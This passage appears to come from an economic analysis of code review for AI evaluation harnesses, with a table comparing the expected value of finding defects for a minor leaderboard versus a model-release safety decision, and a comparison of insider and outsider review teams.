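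The table compares two cases, using assumed chances and losses. In the first, a small company uses a minor leaderboard to choose a model. If a defect leads it to the wrong one, a developer spends 20 hours switching to another, which costs about $1,840. In the second, an AI developer uses the harness to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a wrong decision costs $10 million in harm, delay or lost sales.

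| | Minor leaderboard | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defects found | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Chance that one causes a wrong decision | 10% | 1% |
| Loss from a wrong decision | $1,840 | $10 million |
| Value of the review | $635 | $345,000 |
| Cost at Fagan's rates | $10,800 | $10,800 |

The leaderboard review would lose money even at Aetna's rates, which lower the cost to $2,400. If about 17 companies relied on the leaderboard in the same way, the review would pay for itself at Fagan's rates, and four would be enough at Aetna's. But no single company would have reason to pay for it, so the leaderboard's owner or a funder would have to.

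Users may also run the same harness with different settings. Zhao and colleagues found that many scoring errors arise only with certain settings. Finding a defect in code that the leaderboard never runs doesn't help the leaderboard's users, so reviewers should know which settings matter before they start.

For the release decision, the review is easily worth its cost. It would break even if each extra defect it found had about a 1 in 3,200 chance of causing a wrong decision. If the harness started with only two defects, the review would find about a third of an extra defect on average and would still be worth $34,500. The result depends much less on the guesses about reviewers than on the $10 million and the 1%, which only the developer can estimate.

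Outsiders can pass the test without being the best people to hire. If the audit also catches half of what insiders would find, an insider team would still find nearly one more new defect than an outside team. In the release case, that defect is worth about $95,000, much more than the few thousand dollars saved on wages by choosing outsiders. Outsiders could still be worth hiring in addition to insiders. After an insider review and an automated audit, an independent outside team would find about 1.9 more defects, worth $186,000. Even if shared blind spots removed 90% of that value, the remaining $18,600 would exceed the cost of the outside team.
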